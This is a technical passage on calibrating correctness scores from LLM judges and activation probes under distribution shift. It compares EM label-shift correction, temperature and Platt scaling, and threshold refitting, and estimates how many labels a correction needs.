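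An audit of language models as judges supports the view that the label-shift assumption is at fault. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked thirteen models to rate another model's answers to questions in eight areas, including mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and summarisation. Each judge saw a reference answer and rated the other model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. These ratings estimate answer correctness, as a probe's scores do, but they are written numbers rather than readings of activations, and the judge doesn't have to know the answer itself.

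In a pure label shift simulated from the judges' records, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and correction with the true class ratio lowered it to 0.173. On real transfers between areas, EM was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than that of the raw scores, raising it by 0.023. It made 49% of transfers worse. On answers from a second model, EM raised the average by 0.043 and made 59% of transfers worse. Sampling error may have contributed, since EM had only 16 unlabelled scores for each real transfer.

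### A change in accuracy is a weak warning

A larger change in accuracy might mean worse calibration. Afrin and Shihab tested a version of this idea on 448 transfers between areas, using eight of the judges. They fitted Platt scaling on source labels and measured how much it changed the Brier score in the new area. If larger changes in accuracy made the fitted map less useful, the size of the accuracy change should correlate with the change in Brier score.

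The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On answers from the second model it was 0.09. The Brier score of the raw ratings on 16 labelled answers from the new area predicted the recalibrated scores' error more reliably, for both sets of answers.

A simple inequality explains why the accuracy change is a poor guide. If the scores matched accuracy on average in the source set, then

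calibration error ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean score|

A large change in accuracy therefore proves miscalibration only if the mean score failed to follow it. On EntityQuestions, the trivia probe's mean score did follow it. Conversely, scores can be badly wrong even when accuracy hasn't changed. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the answers score 0.75 and half score 0.25. If 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are right, accuracy is 50%, the same as if the scores were calibrated, yet every score is off by 0.5.

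The inequality also gives a statistical test that rejects a recalibration map only when its error must exceed a chosen limit. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each area, the test detected only 13% of the maps whose error was over 0.10, so labels are more useful for fitting a correction than for proving that one is needed.

### Recalibrating on target labels

The judge audit also measured how much 16 labels from the new area can improve the ratings. The table shows results for the same 448 transfers, where the raw ratings had an average Brier score of 0.414.

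| Method | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Source area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Source area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

These gains look large because the raw ratings were poor. The best result is an average Brier score of 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Temperature scaling can achieve this result just by pulling extreme ratings towards the middle. Platt scaling also has an intercept, but it did worse with 16 labels, probably because it has to estimate two numbers instead of one.

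Four larger judges gave better raw ratings, with an average Brier score of 0.299. For them, Platt scaling on labels from the source area raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse. Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new area lowered it by 0.118. Using a calibration map from another area seems to help mainly when the raw ratings are so poor that making them less extreme in almost any way improves them.

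A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab also tried a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other areas raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, by contrast, refitting only the decision threshold appeared to fix nearly everything. The study's probes of video-language models are built much like correctness probes, but they estimate whether the video shown so far contains the evidence for an answer, regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

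The most extreme transfer was between two sets of video segments, with the evidence present in 68.8% of the training segments and 13.1% of the new ones. The probe still ranked the new segments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, but its mean score was 0.94 and its ECE 0.81. This isn't label shift, because a fall in the base rate should have lowered the mean score, which instead rose well above the training set's base rate. Even with both true base rates, prior correction would subtract 2.69 from the log-odds and turn a score of 0.94 into about 0.5, still far above 13.1%.

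The researchers then refitted the threshold on eight labelled videos. In seven tests where the base rate had changed, this recovered 92.7% of the accuracy lost to the misplaced threshold. Refitting on eight videos takes many more than eight labels, because each video contributes many segments. The transfer above had about 90 labelled segments per video.

Even after refitting, the threshold in that transfer was slightly less accurate (86.5%) than a constant answer of "not ready" (86.9%). The best possible threshold reached 86.8%. Across all seven tests, the best threshold beat the constant answer by at most 2.8 percentage points. In five tests with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the original threshold was already nearly optimal, and refitting it on eight videos lowered accuracy.

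### How many labels a correction needs

Counting right answers in a small graded sample gives only a rough estimate of the base rate. With n independent labels, the estimate's standard error is √(π′(1 − π′)/n), where π′ is the true target base rate. If the source base rate is known exactly, the log-odds shift in prior correction has a standard error of approximately 1/√(n·π′(1 − π′)). The table applies these formulas to the fall in base rate from 70% to 30%, for which the correct shift is −1.695 and an old score of 0.9 should become 0.62. The last column gives the error of the shift at 6.6% accuracy, as on SimpleQA.

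| Labels | Error of base rate at 30% | Error of log-odds shift | Corrected value of 0.9 (95% range) | Error of log-odds shift at 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 0.31 | 0.47 to 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.69 | 0.28 |

With 16 labels, the direction of the shift is fairly certain but its size isn't, so the corrected score could fall on either side of the 0.8 threshold in the earlier decision rule. With 50 labels, the score almost certainly stays below the threshold.

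Fitting an intercept to the same graded answers doesn't require label shift, but it is somewhat less precise than prior correction when label shift holds. By the formula given earlier, the intercept's standard error in this example is about 0.72 with 16 labels, 0.41 with 50 and 0.20 with 200. The loss of precision is small compared with the error that wrongly assuming label shift can cause. On EntityQuestions, an intercept fitted on 16 labels would have a standard error of about 0.8, while prior correction with the exact base rate would be off by 2.0.

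Öhman and Koufakou found that the number of labels needed varied by dataset. For film subtitles, about 50 random labels did nearly as well as the full set of 2,810. Reddit comments needed more, because most emotions are rare there and small samples often contained no positive cases. When the researchers made sure that each sample included both classes, 25 labels were nearly enough. For social media posts, extra labels helped little, which suggests that most of the remaining error wasn't due to sampling.

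Correctness probes face the same difficulty when right answers are rare. At an accuracy of 6.6%, a random sample of 16 answers has about a one-in-three chance of containing no right answers, and a sample of 50 has about a 3% chance. If a sample contains none, the estimated log-odds of the base rate are minus infinity, and prior correction would set every score to zero.

All of these figures assume independent labels. Ten answers to each of 20 questions provide 200 labels, but a model often gets all ten answers to a question right or all ten wrong, so the estimate is less precise than one from 200 different questions. The same applies to neighbouring segments of one video. If only a limited number of answers can be graded, it is better to grade one answer to each of many questions.
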